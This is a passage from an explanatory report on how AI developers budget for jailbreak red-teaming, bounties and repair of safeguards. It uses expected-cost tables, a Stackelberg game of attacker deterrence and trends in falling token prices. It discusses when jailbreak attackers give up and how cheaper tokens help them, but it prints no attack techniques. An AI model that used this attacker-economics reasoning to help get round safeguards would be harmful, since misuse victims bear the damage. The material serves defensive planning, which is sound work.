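The developer thinks there is a 70% chance that criminal groups are as fast as its red team and a 30% chance that they are twice as fast. The 30% is its margin for stronger attackers. The expected damage from selling the model openly is 0.7 × $4 million + 0.3 × $20 million, or $8.8 million a year. That is more than the $8 million cost of the restriction, so without further evidence the developer should restrict the model.

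It could also pay for an open bounty to see whether outsiders find jailbreaks faster than the people it hired. The bounty is worth paying for only if its result could change the decision. The table shows the expected cost over one year, from both attacks and the restriction, for bounties of different accuracy.

| Chance that the bounty gives the right answer | Expected cost | Most the bounty is worth |
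|---|---|---|
| No bounty | $8.0 million | |
| 55% | $8.0 million | $0 |
| 60% | $7.8 million | $0.2 million |
| 80% | $6.5 million | $1.5 million |
| 100% | $5.2 million | $2.8 million |

At 55% accuracy, the developer would restrict the model whatever the bounty found, so it shouldn't pay for the information. At 80%, a $400,000 bounty would be a good investment. If the developer runs it and outsiders turn out to be no faster than the hired pairs, the chance that criminals are twice as fast falls from 30% to about 10%. The expected damage falls to $5.5 million, so the developer can sell the model openly.

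This calculation counts damage to victims as if it were the developer's own loss. A company that considered only its own losses would spend too little on testing, since other people would suffer most of the harm from its mistakes. Irregular similarly recommends spending on tests in proportion to the damage that misuse could cause.

Later tests are usually worth less than earlier ones. After the bounty, a perfectly accurate test would be worth at most about $1.2 million to the developer, less than half of what it was worth before. At some point, the developer would do more good by spending another $400,000 on fixing what the testers had already found.

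### Dividing money between testing and repair

*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) analyses this choice mathematically, starting with how repairs add up. Suppose a system has 100 weaknesses, and each round of testing samples one at random. If each repair fixes only the weakness the testers found, fixing them all takes about 519 rounds on average. If the weaknesses fall into ten families of ten, and each repair fixes a whole family, it takes about 29 rounds. A developer can therefore do much less testing by fixing the cause of a jailbreak instead of blocking one prompt.

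This assumes that repairs work and that later updates don't undo them. Majumdar and Chavan recommend keeping a growing collection of past attacks and testing every update against all of them. The collection should also include harmless requests, because a filter that blocked everything would otherwise pass.

They then analyse a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other sees it before responding. The defender first decides how much to spend on finding weaknesses and on repairing the system after a break-in. The attacker then decides how hard to search. Both sides race to find a weakness, and if the attacker finds one first, it profits until the defender repairs the system.

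The attacker gives up if

*m* × *μ* ≥ *v* × *r* ÷ *c*

For the defender, *m* is the rate at which testing finds weaknesses and *μ* is the rate of repair after a break-in. For the attacker, *v* is profit per unit of time, *r* is how quickly a unit of effort finds weaknesses, and *c* is the cost of that effort.

In the paper's main example, *v* is 4 and everything else is 1, so the defender has to raise *m* × *μ* from 1 to 4 to deter the attacker. It could quadruple either rate or double both. If an extra unit of testing costs the same as an extra unit of repair, doubling both is cheaper because it takes two extra units instead of three.

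Complete deterrence may still cost more than it saves. In the same example, a break-in costs the defender 8 per unit of time, and complete deterrence is worthwhile only if a unit of testing costs no more than 1 or a unit of repair no more than 0.25. When testing costs 1.5 and repair costs 2, the defender does best by buying a little of each, though the attacker still wins the race a third of the time.

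Faster repair helps even when it doesn't make break-ins less likely. Majumdar and Chavan compare a defender that can spend only on testing with one that can also spend on repair. At one attack cost, both have a 58% chance of a break-in, but paying for faster repair cuts the expected time under attack from 0.58 to 0.25 units. When attacks cost even less, the best plan is to spend all the additional money on repair.

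This is a good argument for not spending a whole safeguard budget on red-teaming. The developer of model C might reduce harm more by detecting and blocking jailbreaks within hours than by paying for another 4,000 hours of searching. The argument applies less to irreversible harm. Blocking a jailbreak doesn't take back weapon instructions that an attacker has already copied, so preventing the first success is far more important.

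Other assumptions limit how far the results apply. The game assumes that the attacker wants profit, knows how strong the defences are and pays for its search in advance, but a state might value its target so highly that no realistic spending on defence would deter it. The game also assumes that the defender's returns never diminish, so the tenth specialist adds as much as the first. Human and automated testing are treated as substitutes, and the defender buys whichever finds weaknesses more cheaply, although in Nasr and colleagues' contest people broke scenarios that the automated search could not. Majumdar and Chavan chose their figures to illustrate the theory and did not fit them to real attacks, so developers can use the game to think about how to divide a budget but shouldn't take the amounts from it.

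### Why budgets expire

A budget that matches an attacker's today may be too small in a few months because the attacker's money will buy more. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) studied prices from April 2024 to November 2025. Among the best-value models, the price of a given level of performance on three benchmarks fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 per year. At that rate, the price halves every 3.6 to 5.2 months, and an attack that costs $4,000 now would cost $400 to $800 in a year.

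The rate of decline varied widely. On a set of difficult science questions, the price fell 31-fold per year for the highest level of performance but only 1.7-fold for the lowest. Cyberattacks could follow a different trend. Part of the decline came from newer models that did the same work for less, so an attacker might have to switch models to benefit.

Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the most capable models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 per year, because the models were larger and used more tokens to reason. A tester's fixed dollar budget therefore covers less and less of what the newest model can do. Meanwhile, attackers can reproduce last year's dangerous results more and more cheaply. Irregular suggests reporting token counts alongside dollar costs so readers can update the figures when prices change.

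Falling prices can also make attackers harder to deter. In Majumdar and Chavan's game, halving the attacker's cost doubles the level of testing and repair needed for deterrence. If an attacker's costs were mostly tokens and fell fivefold in a year, the defender would need to raise *m* × *μ* fivefold to maintain deterrence.

The developer of model C found that it could sell the model openly if criminals were as fast as its red team, but not if they were twice as fast. A group that relied on automated searches could double its attempts once token prices halved, which might take less than four months. The developer therefore scheduled a full retest for three months after release.

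Events such as a price cut, a published jailbreak, a better tool for automated attacks or a change to the safeguards should trigger an earlier retest. Clymer and colleagues recommend that red-teamers keep working after release and watch social media and black markets for new methods. They can then spend months on a search that would have delayed the launch if done beforehand.

Developers should also reassess the safeguards when the model is sold in a new way. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends assessing safeguards separately for each major form of deployment, because the same model may have different protections on different platforms. If a cloud company offered model C without account bans, the 800-hour average would no longer apply there, since it includes the time an attacker loses to bans.
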